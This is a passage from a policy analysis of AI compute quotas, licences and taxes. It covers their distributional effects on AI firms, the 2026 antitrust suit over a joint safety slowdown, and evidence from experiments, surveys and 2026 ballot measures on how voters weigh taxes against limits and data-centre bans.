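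The equivalence is exact only if the firms have no power over prices. In the four-firm example, an auction raises 9, while a tax that produces the same quantity raises 6.75. The firms were already holding back output to keep the price up, so a smaller tax is enough to reach that quantity, and they keep the rest of the rent.

If the government gives licences away, the rule for dividing them can matter to a firm as much as the size of the quota. The table applies two rules to Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, assuming a quota equivalent to 5 million H100 chips.

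| Developer | Compute used (millions) | Licences by past use | Equal shares | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.42 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.29 | 1.00 | −0.29 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.97 | 1.00 | +0.03 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 | +0.19 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.50 | 1.00 | +0.50 |

If a licence to run one chip for a year traded at $5,000, switching from past use to equal shares would cost OpenAI about $2.1 billion a year and bring SpaceXAI about $2.5 billion. Allocations based on past use also depend on the base year. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent Colossus 1, a SpaceXAI data centre with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. Counting those chips as Anthropic's would give it about 245,000 more licences under the past-use rule and leave SpaceXAI with fewer. If firms know in advance that officials will count past use, they have a reason to run as much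 compute as possible before the count.

If firms can trade allowances, equal shares would make OpenAI pay its smaller rivals for them, but under Bornstein and Bedi's model it would have no reason to serve fewer users than under any other division of the same total. Bornstein and Bedi nevertheless reject equal shares as unfair to the leaders. They argue that OpenAI, with hundreds of millions of users, would have to cut back its service if it received no more than a small company such as Harvey AI, which would be true if firms could not trade.

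In their model, a firm can also end up better off. In the earlier case where its use falls from 10 units to 5, the firm breaks even if it receives 6.67 free allowances and sells the 1.67 it doesn't need. But every sale needs a buyer, so identical firms can't all gain this way. The money comes from other firms, rather than from customers as in the four-firm example.

If licences can be traded, one firm can buy most of them and may profit by leaving some unused. Suppose the quota is 4 units and one firm holds licences for 3. If its competitors use the remaining unit, the firm earns most by using 2.5 and leaving half a unit idle, which raises the price from 6 to 6.5. A regulator could prevent this by cancelling unused licences or limiting how many one firm may hold.

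### Owners, renters, leaders and followers

A quota can set developers against the cloud companies they rent from. In a hypothetical country, 100 chips each cost $1 an hour to run and rent for $3, because developers want more chips than exist. The government then limits use to 80 chips. If developers hold the licences, chip owners have 100 chips to rent but customers for only 80, so competition pushes the rent down towards $1. If data-centre owners hold the licences, they can charge more than $3. OpenAI and Anthropic would gain from licences for developers, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle from licences for data centres. Google and Meta would do reasonably well either way.

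A small tax on the same chips would fall mostly on the owners. Developers are already paying as much as they are willing to pay for 100 chips, so an owner taxed $0.50 an hour can't pass the tax on and keeps $2.50 of the $3. Every chip still earns more than it costs to run, so use doesn't fall. The tax would reduce compute only later, by discouraging owners from building more. This example is close to conditions in early 2026, when Epoch AI described a tight supply of compute and a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of AI chips.

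The choice of tax base also divides the firms.

| Kind of firm | Tax per unit of compute | Tax on AI revenue | Tax on electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that rent (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Pay once owners can raise rents | Pay on most of what they sell | Pay through rents |
| Developers inside chip owners (Google, Meta) | Pay on all the chips they use | Pay little where AI improves another product | Pay directly |
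| Other cloud owners (Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle) | Bear most of it while chips are scarce | Pay on AI services they sell | Bear most of it while chips are scarce |
| Developers that give models away | Pay for training only | Pay almost nothing | Pay for training only |
| Foreign developers | Escape it on chips abroad | Pay if the customer's country collects it | Escape it on power abroad |

A sales tax on rented compute can give chip owners a large advantage over firms that rent. Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, which also covers part of a second data centre, costs up to $15 billion a year. A 5% sales tax would add as much as $750 million a year to that bill, while SpaceXAI would owe nothing on the chips it kept for its own models.

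A tax on AI revenue would hit Anthropic hardest relative to its size, since it sells little besides AI. Its annual revenue rate had reportedly reached almost $45 billion by May 2026, so a 10% tax on all of it would come to about $4.5 billion a year. Meta uses much of its compute to choose the posts and advertisements people see, and a tax on sales of AI services would not cover that use.

An electricity tax would hardly affect any of them. OpenAI's data centres had an average capacity of about 1.25 gigawatts in 2025. Running them at full power all year would have incurred about $570 million in tax at the $0.052 per kilowatt-hour mentioned earlier, less than 4% of the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on compute. The tax would also slightly favour firms that can afford the newest chips. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI got about 1.8 times as much compute from each megawatt at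 the end of 2025 as it did two years before, so a competitor still using 2023-era chips would pay about 1.8 times as much tax for the same work.

Leaders and followers have different interests too. Licences based on past use preserve the existing ranking, which suits a leader and hurts a company that is growing fast. At the end of 2025, an equal cap of 1 million chips per developer would have forced OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to cut back and left Meta and SpaceXAI free to catch up. A compute tax also helps followers somewhat. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a company that matches a leader's model a year later uses about a sixth of the compute and pays about a sixth of the tax.

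### Does licensing protect incumbents?

Newcomers already depend heavily on the largest companies. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) describes how start-ups have to get computing credits or contracts from the big cloud companies because building their own infrastructure costs too much. The paper also argues that scarce compute gives the companies that control it a reason to entrench their position, including through policy advocacy. The fear is that a licence would add another barrier for newcomers.

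The height of the barrier depends on how the government issues licences and whether firms can trade them. Suppose a fifth firm with a better method can supply a unit for 3 instead of 4. If the government has given all the licences to the four incumbents and doesn't allow trade, the newcomer can't enter. If it does allow trade, the newcomer can buy licences for a little over 3 each and still earn almost 1 per unit. The incumbents lose nothing by selling, because the total is fixed and the price stays at 7, but the newcomer has to pay its competitors to enter the market. In an auction, it would pay the government on the same terms as everyone else.

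Under the tax of 2.25, the newcomer can enter without permission. The price falls from 7 to 6.71, and the incumbents' combined profit falls from 2.25 to 0.84. The entry is good for competition, but it also raises the amount of compute from 3 to 3.29, so the government has to raise the tax if it wants to hold the total at 3. A quota prevents this increase and also protects the incumbents' profits.

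A safety licence with no fixed total protects incumbents only if the paperwork or the wait for approval keeps others out. Bornstein and Bedi cite an estimate that companies spend up to $35,000 a year to comply with the European Union's AI Act, not counting certification. That is a real expense for a small start-up but trivial for a company about to train a frontier model. Vipra and Myers West put the full cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at probably more than $100 million. Long or unpredictable delays in approval would be a more serious problem.

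Supporters of licensing reply that thresholds exempt small firms. That helps the many companies that adapt existing models and will never come near 10²⁵ FLOP. It does less for the few that could challenge the leaders, since they must eventually cross the threshold unless their methods are efficient enough to reach the frontier with less compute. Raising the threshold would help challengers, but exempt firms would then act like the outside suppliers in the four-firm example, keeping the incumbents' profits down but also weakening the limit.

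Taxes can also create barriers. Faivre and Cen expect companies to split up or relabel their activities to stay below a tax threshold. They also warn that taxing every kind of training would discourage smaller companies from adapting models to their needs and push them towards ready-made ones, which would probably help the large developers that sell those models. In general, though, they think a tax is easier on small firms than new AI rules that may require them to hire compliance staff.

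### When firms agree on a limit themselves

A perfect cartel of the four firms would also choose to sell three units. If the firms agreed to sell 0.75 units each, the price would be 7 and their combined profit 9, as under the free quota. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to make such agreements, and in September 2026 a group of chatbot subscribers accused the leading AI companies of making one.

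*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the case. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down together for safety. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying subscribers sued on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers, arguing that a joint slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable. In November, a judge refused SpaceXAI's request to separate itself from the case, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). That ruling didn't settle whether public statements of support amount to an agreement.

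The alleged agreement concerns the pace of development, not the amount of service sold, but firms could profit from slowing development too. Suppose each of the four firms earns 1.44 and has to spend 1 on a new training run only because its customers would otherwise leave for competitors that did the same. If all four skipped the run, each would keep its customers and save 1, but no firm can safely skip it alone. In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and the plaintiffs cite it as an early sign of coordination.

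A firm sincerely worried about the safety of its own technology could also say the same thing, since it faces the same pressure from competitors. The profit motive for a slowdown is weaker if developers outside the agreement use the time to catch up, or if better models bring in new customers, because a slowdown would then reduce the firms' growth.

President Trump has asked why industry leaders would want regulation that, "if strongly implemented, will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". In the four-firm example, whether a free quota hurts the firms depends on how strict it is. A quota of 3 raises their profits by more than half, and only a quota below 1.2 makes them worse off.

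The plaintiffs do not object if a company slows down on its own, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in 1961, when it held in *Noerr* that competitors may lobby together for a law that would restrict competition. Amodei had suggested that the government issue a narrow waiver for safety discussions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that work on safety need not wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

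Unlike a private agreement, a legal limit is set in public by officials, who can tighten it beyond what suits the firms and apply it to companies that never agreed to it. A private agreement tends to break down because each firm can gain by exceeding its share. If three of the firms keep to 0.75 units, the fourth can raise its profit from 2.25 to 3.52 by selling 1.875. A government that punishes firms for exceeding their licences removes that incentive, which makes the limit more effective at reducing compute and also makes it a more reliable cartel than the firms could run themselves. If the licences are free, the firms still collect the cartel's profit of 9, but legally. An auction would give that money to the public without allowing any more compute.

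## How voters judge taxes and limits in experiments and referendums

Many people vote against taxes that would make them better off, although voters who cared only about their own gains would often favour a tax for the revenue. Almost all the direct evidence on how people choose between taxes and limits comes from environmental and health policy.

### Laboratory votes on taxes and limits

Economists set the payoffs in laboratory experiments, so they can check whether self-interest explains a vote. In *Do you not like Pigou, or do you not understand him?*, Kallbekken, Kroll and Cherry (2011) created a small market in which some buyers' purchases imposed costs on others, and asked participants to vote on a tax that would correct this. They found tax aversion, meaning that people opposed a tax even though it would raise their own earnings. Support seemed to rise when the revenue went to a narrower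 group of people. Participants also liked the same charge better when the experimenters called it a "fee".

Cherry, Kallbekken and Kroll (2012) added subsidies and limits to the comparison in *The Acceptability of Efficiency-enhancing Environmental Taxes, Subsidies and Regulation*. The 95 participants at Colorado State University traded in groups of five. Each could buy up to eight units of an imaginary good at a fixed price of 38 tokens, and every unit bought cost each of the other four buyers 3 tokens. With no policy, each buyer does best by buying six units and ends up with 55 tokens. If everybody bought four instead, each would lose 9 tokens by buying two fewer units but gain 24 because the other four would buy eight fewer in total, so everybody would earn 70.

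Three policies lead to this result: a tax of 12 tokens per unit, with the revenue shared equally; a subsidy of 12 tokens for each unit a buyer does not take, which the group pays for in equal shares; and a limit of four units per person. The participants also voted on weaker versions (a tax or subsidy of 6 tokens, or a limit of five units), which would raise earnings to 65.

| Share voting for | Tax | Subsidy | Limit |
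|---|---|---|---|
| Full measure over no policy | 47.5% | 55.7% | 44.2% |
| Half measure over no policy | 57.5% | 55.7% | 66.3% |
| Full measure over half measure | 62.5% | 85.7% | 48.4% |

All the buyers had identical payoffs, so in Alesina and Passarelli's model they would all vote for the full measure. But in the experiment, about half voted against it, whichever instrument they were offered. Distrust of the government probably doesn't explain this, because the experimenters returned all the tax revenue automatically.

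Cherry and colleagues conclude that people like subsidies best and limits least, and attribute this to a dislike of coercion. Their evidence for ranking limits below taxes is weak. In their statistical model, support for the limit is 21 points lower than support for the tax, but across all the votes, 53% favoured the limit and 56% the tax. Every participant also voted on the limit in the middle of the session, between two rounds of votes on a tax or a subsidy, so adjusting for timing can't separate a dislike of limits from the effect of voting on them at that point. There is clearer evidence that participants much preferred a mild limit to the strict one that would have earned them more.

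Opposition to a tax can also fade once people have experienced it. In *The impact of trial runs on the acceptability of environmental taxes* (Cherry, Kallbekken and Kroll, 2014), a trial period overcame the initial aversion to two versions of a corrective tax. Combining a tax with a more popular policy seems to help less. *Can Policy Packaging Help Overcome Pigouvian Tax Aversion?* (Andreassen, Kallbekken and Rosendahl, 2023) found that support for a tax and a subsidy together was the average of support for each alone.

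### Voters who overlook how others will respond

People may reject a useful tax because they don't expect it to change what others do. Suppose two neighbours can each burn their rubbish or pay to have it taken away. If both burn it, each has a payoff of 4, and if neither does, each has 8. If only one burns it, that neighbour gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each neighbour does better by burning, whatever the other does, so both burn and get 4.

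A tax of 3 on burning reverses this. Burning now brings 7 instead of 10 if the other neighbour doesn't burn, and 1 instead of 4 if the other does. Both neighbours stop burning, and each gets 8 and pays no tax. But a voter who assumes the neighbour will keep burning expects at most 2 with the tax, instead of 4 without it, and so votes against it.

*The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster, 2018) tested this explanation in a laboratory. A majority of participants voted against policies that imposed a direct cost but would have helped everyone by changing behaviour. Participants also supported policies that offered an immediate benefit but then left everyone worse off. They voted this way because they underestimated how much a new policy would change other people's choices.

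Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026), in *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, tried to design a reform that even voters with this bias would accept. Participants chose between an inefficient status quo and a reform that would make them better off. Only 27.5% supported the reform when it resembled a corrective tax. Support rose to 41.7% when the experimenters added "priority" incentives, which make the reform attractive even to people who wrongly expect others not to adjust their behaviour. A policy that used only priority incentives received 70% support. Most of the difference came from participants who had the bias, which is good evidence that the bias caused the opposition.

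Overlooking how other people will respond to a policy should reduce support for taxes more than for limits, because voters can see from a limit of four units how much everybody else will buy, but have to work it out under a tax. Yet the limit did no better than the tax when Cherry and colleagues put the full measures to a vote. This mistake may therefore better explain why voters reject useful policies in general than why they choose one instrument over another.

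### What people prefer in surveys

*Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries between March 2021 and March 2022, asking about each policy separately. The table gives the share of respondents who somewhat or strongly supported each policy, excluding those who had watched one of the study's explanatory videos.

| Policy | High-income countries | Middle-income countries |
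|---|---|---|
| Ban on polluting cars in city centres | 60% | 71% |
| Ban on combustion-engine cars | 43% | 64% |
| Carbon tax that funds environmental infrastructure | 63% | 75% |
| Carbon tax that pays for income tax cuts | 57% | 69% |
| Carbon tax that pays cash to the poorest households | 54% | 73% |
| Carbon tax that pays equal cash to all households | 38% | 61% |
| Carbon tax that pays for corporate tax cuts | 37% | 58% |

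In high-income countries, support for a carbon tax varied by 26 points depending on how the government would use the revenue. The gap in support between a ban on combustion-engine cars and a carbon tax with equal payments was only five points. It is therefore too simple to say that the public prefers bans to taxes, especially since the bans and taxes in the survey were not equally strict. On any given policy, about a third of respondents were neither for nor against, so a campaign could change many of these results. The samples in middle-income countries contained too many educated people and city dwellers.

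These answers fit the voting model poorly. In the three-group example, equal payments make the tax attractive to light users, but in the survey they were among the least popular uses of the revenue. Many people apparently want the money to help solve the problem. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found that the strongest predictors of support for a policy were the beliefs that it would reduce emissions, that it would not hurt poorer households, and that the respondent's own household would not lose. Videos that explained how policies worked increased support for them. A video about the damage from climate change made people more willing to donate and sign a petition, but hardly changed their views on policy.

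In *Prices or bans?*, Andor, Eßer and colleagues (2026) asked 4,040 Germans to assume that the government had already decided to reduce either car traffic in city centres or the consumption of sugary drinks, and then to choose between a ban and a charge at five different prices. Forcing this choice matters because somebody who opposes both a carbon tax and a ban may simply oppose climate policy. The sample was older than the German population, with an average age of 61.

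In the group given no extra information, an average of 64% chose the ban for sugar and 47% chose it for traffic. The price had opposite effects in the two cases.

| Choice | Chose the charge | Chose the ban |
|---|---|---|
| City toll of €2, or bans on certain days by number plate | 49.0% | 27.5% |
| City toll of €10, or the same bans | 28.4% | 48.1% |
| Sugar tax of 10 cents a litre, or limits on advertising and display | 26.6% | 63.5% |
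| Sugar tax of 50 cents a litre, or the same limits | 35.6% | 54.4% |

The toll lost support as it became more expensive, as one would expect if drivers were thinking about their own costs. The sugar tax gained support, perhaps because people thought a tax of 10 cents would achieve nothing. People can also avoid a sugar tax by choosing another drink, while many think they need their cars. Stricter bans were more popular than milder ones when the alternative was a charge. The milder limit was more popular in the laboratory, but the alternative there was no policy.

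Respondents' views on effectiveness also mattered. When they were told that the lowest charge would reduce traffic or consumption by 20%, the share who chose the ban at every price fell by about five percentage points. Telling them that charges may fall harder on poorer households reduced consistent support for the toll, but not for the sugar tax.

### Hidden costs, distrust and permission to do harm

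Opponents of a tax may object for three reasons. They can see what a tax costs them, whereas a limit raises prices less visibly. They may not trust the government to return the money or spend it well. They may also think it wrong to let anyone pay for permission to do harm. No study tests all three against one another, but several help to separate them.

The best evidence on hidden costs comes from *Prices vs. Quantities from a Citizen's Perspective* (Funke, Konc and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 13,665 people in seven European countries in late 2022. Half of them read about a carbon tax and half about emissions trading, in which the government caps total emissions and firms buy permits. The two policies could be economically equivalent. Both groups read that industry would pay first and that goods would become more expensive in proportion to their emissions.

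The tax had 36% support and 27% opposition. Emissions trading had nearly the same support, at 35%, but opposition was about 8 points lower, so trading mostly shifted people from opposition to no clear opinion. The result varied by country, and in Germany trading increased opposition by 8 points.

Of the people who read about the tax, 57% expected it to raise their living costs, and the share was 10 points lower for emissions trading. Respondents were also less likely to think that trading would harm the economy or enlarge the government's budget, but more likely to think that firms could easily evade it. Experience probably doesn't explain these beliefs about cost. Funke and colleagues cite evidence that European emissions trading has, if anything, done more economic damage than national carbon taxes.

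They estimate that these differences in expectations about the policies, mainly about costs, explain about 30% of the gap in opposition. The estimate assumes that people disliked the tax because they expected it to be expensive, rather than calling it expensive because they already disliked it. Even on that assumption, the other 70% remains unexplained. The advantage of emissions trading was much smaller among people who said they had heard of the EU's scheme, so the cost of a cap may become easier to see as people get to know it.

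The effect of distrust is harder to isolate. Only about 21% of the people in this survey trusted their government, and those who did were more likely to support carbon pricing. But in the laboratory votes, many people opposed a tax even when the refund was automatic, so distrust can't be the whole explanation. Telling people about refunds doesn't reliably increase support either. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues describe a study by Mildenberger and colleagues in Canada and Switzerland, where governments were already returning carbon-tax revenue. People in both countries underestimated their refunds. Telling them the true amount hardly changed support in Switzerland and reduced it in Canada, particularly among Conservative voters. Mildenberger and colleagues concluded that people's opinions of the tax depended mostly on party loyalty.

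Earmarking, or promising to spend the revenue on a particular purpose, raises support more consistently. It could reassure people who distrust the government, since checking whether a railway exists is easier than following money through a budget. It could also convince people that the policy will work. Only 32% of respondents in the European survey believed that a carbon price would still reduce emissions if the government gave the revenue back to consumers. People who doubt this have a good reason to prefer spending on clean energy to a refund, even if they trust the government. The surveys do not show which effect is larger.

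The evidence for a moral objection to taxes is mixed. In several EU countries, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared a ban on buying combustion-engine cars with a penalty of €10,000 or €100,000 for buying one. The ban was consistently more popular. They suggest that people find it unfair for the rich to pay their way out of a rule that binds everyone else. That is plausible, but buyers may also simply dislike a visible bill of €10,000. The suggested objection is also about inequality, whereas someone who thinks it wrong to sell permission to pollute would object even if everyone had the same income.

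Emissions trading sells permission to pollute even more openly than a tax does, yet on average it met less opposition in Europe. A principled objection to such sales therefore can't explain why people there disliked the tax more. Andor and colleagues also measured whether respondents judged actions by their consequences or by moral rules. This outlook affected whether respondents supported a policy's aim, but hardly affected their choice between a charge and a ban. Only about 7% chose the ban in all 20 decisions. But the measure was very general and didn't cover whether respondents thought it wrong to sell permission to do harm. A person might also accept a charge on lemonade but refuse one on something much more dangerous.

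### Carbon taxes on the ballot in Washington State and Switzerland

Voters in Washington State twice rejected proposals to put a price on carbon, each with a different plan for the revenue. The 2016 proposal, Initiative 732, would have set a tax that soon reached $25 per tonne of carbon dioxide, or about 22 cents per gallon of petrol. The state would have returned the money by cutting its sales tax, paying rebates to low-income working families and reducing a business tax. About 41% voted for it.

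The 2018 proposal, Initiative 1631, started at $15 per tonne. Its supporters called the charge a fee and earmarked most of the revenue for clean energy, with the rest going to forests, water and local communities. It won about 43% of the vote. In the international survey, a carbon tax that funded environmental infrastructure had 25 points more support than one that funded equal payments. In Washington, support rose by less than three points after the proposal changed from tax cuts to earmarked spending.

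Comparing the two votes does not isolate the effect of earmarking, because they took place in different elections and the proposals faced different opponents. Some environmental groups opposed the 2016 proposal because they wanted the state to invest the revenue, while in 2018 oil companies and their allies spent about $31 million campaigning against the fee. But the votes show that a popular use of the revenue and a friendlier name are not enough to win, at least against a well-funded opposition.

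In 2024, about 62% of voters in Washington State voted against repealing a cap on emissions that the legislature had passed three years earlier. The state auctions allowances under the cap and spends the proceeds, and opponents blamed it for higher petrol prices. Voters were deciding whether to abolish a working programme that already paid for local projects, so the result doesn't show that they prefer a cap to a tax. The trial-run experiment suggests that a tax might also have become more popular after two years in force. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a policy which would lose a referendum at the start must remain unpopular.

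In 2015, 92% of Swiss voters rejected a national initiative to replace value-added tax with a tax on non-renewable energy. The result is weak evidence of how voters see ordinary carbon taxes, because the energy tax would have had to replace one of the state's largest sources of revenue. According to Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, research by Carattini and colleagues on a Swiss energy-tax ballot found that people wanted designs that were fairer to poorer households once they had information about who would pay.

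The vote in June 2021 was much closer, with about 52% rejecting a revised climate law. The law would have raised the maximum levy on heating fuels from 120 to 210 francs per tonne of carbon dioxide and added a charge on airline tickets. The government would have returned part of the money to residents and put the rest into a climate fund. Two years later, 59% approved a different law, which set a target of net-zero emissions by 2050 and subsidised new heating systems and clean technology without new taxes or bans.

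The second law avoided a visible charge, but taxpayers still funded the subsidies. Its success fits the laboratory finding that people prefer subsidies to taxes. It doesn't show that they prefer limits, because the law set a national target and didn't ban households from using any particular fuel.

### What carries over to AI

No known survey experiment from 2024 to 2026 compared taxes, licences, caps or moratoria for AI. Predictions of how voters would choose therefore rely on evidence from other policies, most of which differ from AI policies in who seems to pay.

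Drivers pay a fuel tax every time they fill up, whereas many voters would probably expect a tax on large training runs to fall on a few rich companies. That should weaken the objection that a tax has a visible cost, although it may not remove it. In the European survey, 63% thought businesses would bear most of the burden of carbon pricing and only 20% thought consumers would, yet most people who read about the carbon tax expected it to raise their living costs. Opponents of an AI tax could appeal to the same worry, particularly if chatbot subscriptions became more expensive. A token tax would be more like a fuel tax, because consumers might see it on their bills.

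Doubts about whether a tax would work are more likely to carry over to AI compute. Voters can easily understand that a cap prohibits training runs above a certain size, but to support a tax, they have to believe that companies spending billions of dollars would respond to a higher price. The German respondents thought bans were more effective than charges, and they preferred a higher sugar tax to a lower one. Voters might reject a small tax on frontier training in favour of a cap because they think the tax is pointless, even if it costs them nothing.

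A tax on AI compute could be more popular if the revenue went to AI safety or displaced workers, just as carbon taxes are more popular when they fund clean energy. The comparison is weaker for catastrophic risk, because carbon revenue can build wind farms that replace coal, whereas money for safety research may not make a dangerous training run safe. People who believe a new model could kill large numbers of people may also find it unacceptable to let a company build one for a fee. The environmental evidence is little help in estimating how common that reaction would be, because participants in these studies did not have to put a price on a catastrophe.

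## What American voters have said and done about AI and data centres

American voters had dozens of chances to restrict data centres in 2026 and took nearly all of them, but they had hardly any chances to tax data centres. Pollsters have asked about a wider range of policies, including taxes on AI companies and a pause in AI development, and both usually get majority support. It is much less clear which of these two policies people would choose if they could have only one.

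### The ballot measures of 2026

On 3 November, the day of the midterm elections, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres. They favoured limits in 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (Bonatesta, 2026), an article for the election encyclopaedia Ballotpedia.

| Result | Type of measure | Number | Where |
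|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Full ban | 5 | Ohio (3), California, Florida |
| Approved | Partial ban, for example on large data centres only | 12 | Ohio (8), Kansas (3), Maine |
| Approved | Six-month moratorium | 3 | Maine |
| Approved | Zoning rules | 2 | Ohio |
| Approved | Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Approved | Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Illinois |
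| Approved | Financial guarantees from developers seeking tax incentives | 1 | Ohio |
| Defeated | Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Illinois (5), New Jersey, Ohio |
| Defeated | Rezoning of land for a data centre | 4 | Ohio |
| Defeated | Permission to build in a particular area | 1 | Nevada |
| Defeated | Terms for negotiating with a developer | 1 | Ohio |
| Defeated | Review requirement for certain developments | 1 | North Dakota |

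The count of 41 somewhat overstates the number of separate decisions, because nine measures had no legal force and the four rezoning measures all concerned one proposed data centre in Wilmington, Ohio. But the margins were often very wide. In Alhambra, California, 84% voted for a ban, and in Edgewater, Florida, 77% did, according to the law firm Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). Monterey Park, California, had already approved a ban in June by 86% to 14%, according to CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026).

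Many of the partial bans work like caps. *Citizen-led effort ends in landslide win for Ottawa hyperscale data center ban*, by O'Shea Becker, reports that about 72% of voters in Ottawa, Kansas, approved a ten-year ban on data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. One organiser said the group was "just restricting the size", and another suggested spreading 25-megawatt centres over several neighbouring towns. Like a cap on each training run, the ban limits the size of each project but not the total. Fifty 25-megawatt sites would match the average capacity of OpenAI's data centres in 2025. Grove City, Ohio, chose something closer to a licence. Its voters must now approve any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day.

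Voters had also sided with limits in all six local measures decided before 3 November. By mid-November, Ballotpedia's count for the year showed voters siding with limits in 52 of 53 measures, according to Akin.

The exception was Harwood, a town of roughly 800 people in North Dakota. The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour of data centres* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of some 430 voters rejected the review requirement. Applied Digital was already building a large data centre in the town. A councilman feared that if the measure passed, the company would try to remove its site from the town's boundaries and the town might lose the tax revenue. The mayor and the local chamber of commerce campaigned against the measure. The measure's sponsor said of the ballot wording that "even I would've voted no".

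Clarksville, Arkansas, became a second exception on 1 December. About 65% of roughly 1,006 voters approved both up to $55 billion in bonds for a $6.6 billion data centre and a 65% cut in its property tax for 30 years, according to Arkansas Advocate's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* (2026). The developer, Serverfarm, must repay the bonds. Mandan, North Dakota, is due to vote on a ban on 15 December.

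### What a vote on a data centre can show

Nearly every ballot gave voters a choice between a limit and no measure at all. A resident of Alhambra who would have preferred a heavy tax on data centres to a ban could not vote for the tax, so the results don't show that voters prefer limits to taxes.

The few measures about money concerned subsidies. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66% voted to require voter approval before the city creates a large tax incremental district, which uses the growth in an area's property tax to pay for its development. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026) lists this result alongside several proposals that never reached the ballot. In Independence, Missouri, opponents of a data centre wanted a referendum on its tax incentives, but a judge ruled that the ordinance wasn't open to one. Local rules can therefore determine whether residents vote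 on subsidies. Clarksville residents did vote, and chose to tax the data centre less. A leading opponent there wanted the city to renegotiate for a better deal, but that wasn't an option on the ballot.

The 41 results also aren't a random sample of American towns, because votes took place only where somebody cared enough to collect signatures or persuade officials to hold one. In Joplin, Missouri, opponents gathered about 2,800 of the roughly 5,000 signatures they needed, so residents never voted on the rezoning. Opponents can also win without a vote. In Mason, Michigan, the council repealed its data-centre ordinance after receiving a petition.

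Residents who use AI also lose little from a local ban, because a chatbot works just as well when its data centre is in another state. In this they resemble the voters in Alesina and Passarelli's model who do none of the activity and are happy to ban it. But residents do give up jobs and tax revenue. The two towns that sided with the industry both had a data centre under construction and money at stake, which fits the idea that voters become more tolerant of an activity when they share in the proceeds. Two small towns are weak evidence, though. Serverfarm had also given $150,000 to Clarksville's school district, and in Harwood the official campaign may have mattered more than the revenue.

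For the same reason, these votes are weak evidence of what voters think about limits on frontier training. If one town refuses a data centre, a developer can usually train the same model somewhere else, so a voter who fears the model might see no point in a local ban. Other voters might oppose a data centre because of its noise without objecting to the model.

### Opposition to data centres and opinions of AI

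National surveys, which don't depend on which towns choose to hold a vote, also find strong local opposition. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 76% of voters in the NBC News exit poll would oppose a new data centre in their community. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports majority opposition in every state with a closely fought Senate race, and among Republicans nationally. These figures probably come from a single survey, because the polling firm SSRS ran the exit polls for a group of media outlets that included the major television networks (The Standard, *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*, 2026).

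Data centres were also less decisive than some coverage suggested. In the NBC poll, 23% called them crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a major factor. But when voters in the exit poll chose their most important issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second (CBS News, 2026). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September survey of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues. The survey was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, so its sponsor had no reason to want AI ranked last. People readily say that data centres matter when a pollster brings them up, but most care more about other issues.

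Voter support for building data centres across the country fell from 65% in March 2025 to about 36% in April 2026, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). Results also differ widely between pollsters at about the same time. In early March 2026, seven in ten Americans told Gallup that they opposed AI data centres in their area, according to Washington Examiner's *Majority of Americans oppose AI data centers being built in their areas* (2026). Yet in May, Napolitan News Service (2026) found that 49% of registered voters favoured a data centre in their community and 40% opposed one. The trend within one series of surveys is therefore more informative than any single percentage.

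The University of Pennsylvania's series is the best of these for separating views of data centres from views of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compares a survey from February and March with one of 1,320 adult citizens in June and July. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61%. Worsening views of AI can't explain the increase, because the share who expected AI to be bad for the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%, and the share who said the government had done too little to regulate it stayed at 68%.

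Only 29% of people who use AI heavily expected it to harm the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. But 60% of the heavy users opposed a local data centre, almost as many as the 64% of non-users. The voting model predicts that heavy users will resist limits on AI. They may still resist limits that would reduce their own use, which a ban on one nearby site wouldn't do.

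Change Research tested the connection with AI more directly by wording a question differently for half the respondents to its April survey. When the question mentioned AI, 35% supported building data centres nationally and 55% were opposed. When it described them only as places that store and process data, 37% were in favour and 51% were opposed, so people don't seem to need a reminder about AI to object. However, CBS News found that voters who think AI does more harm than good were more likely to oppose a local data centre.

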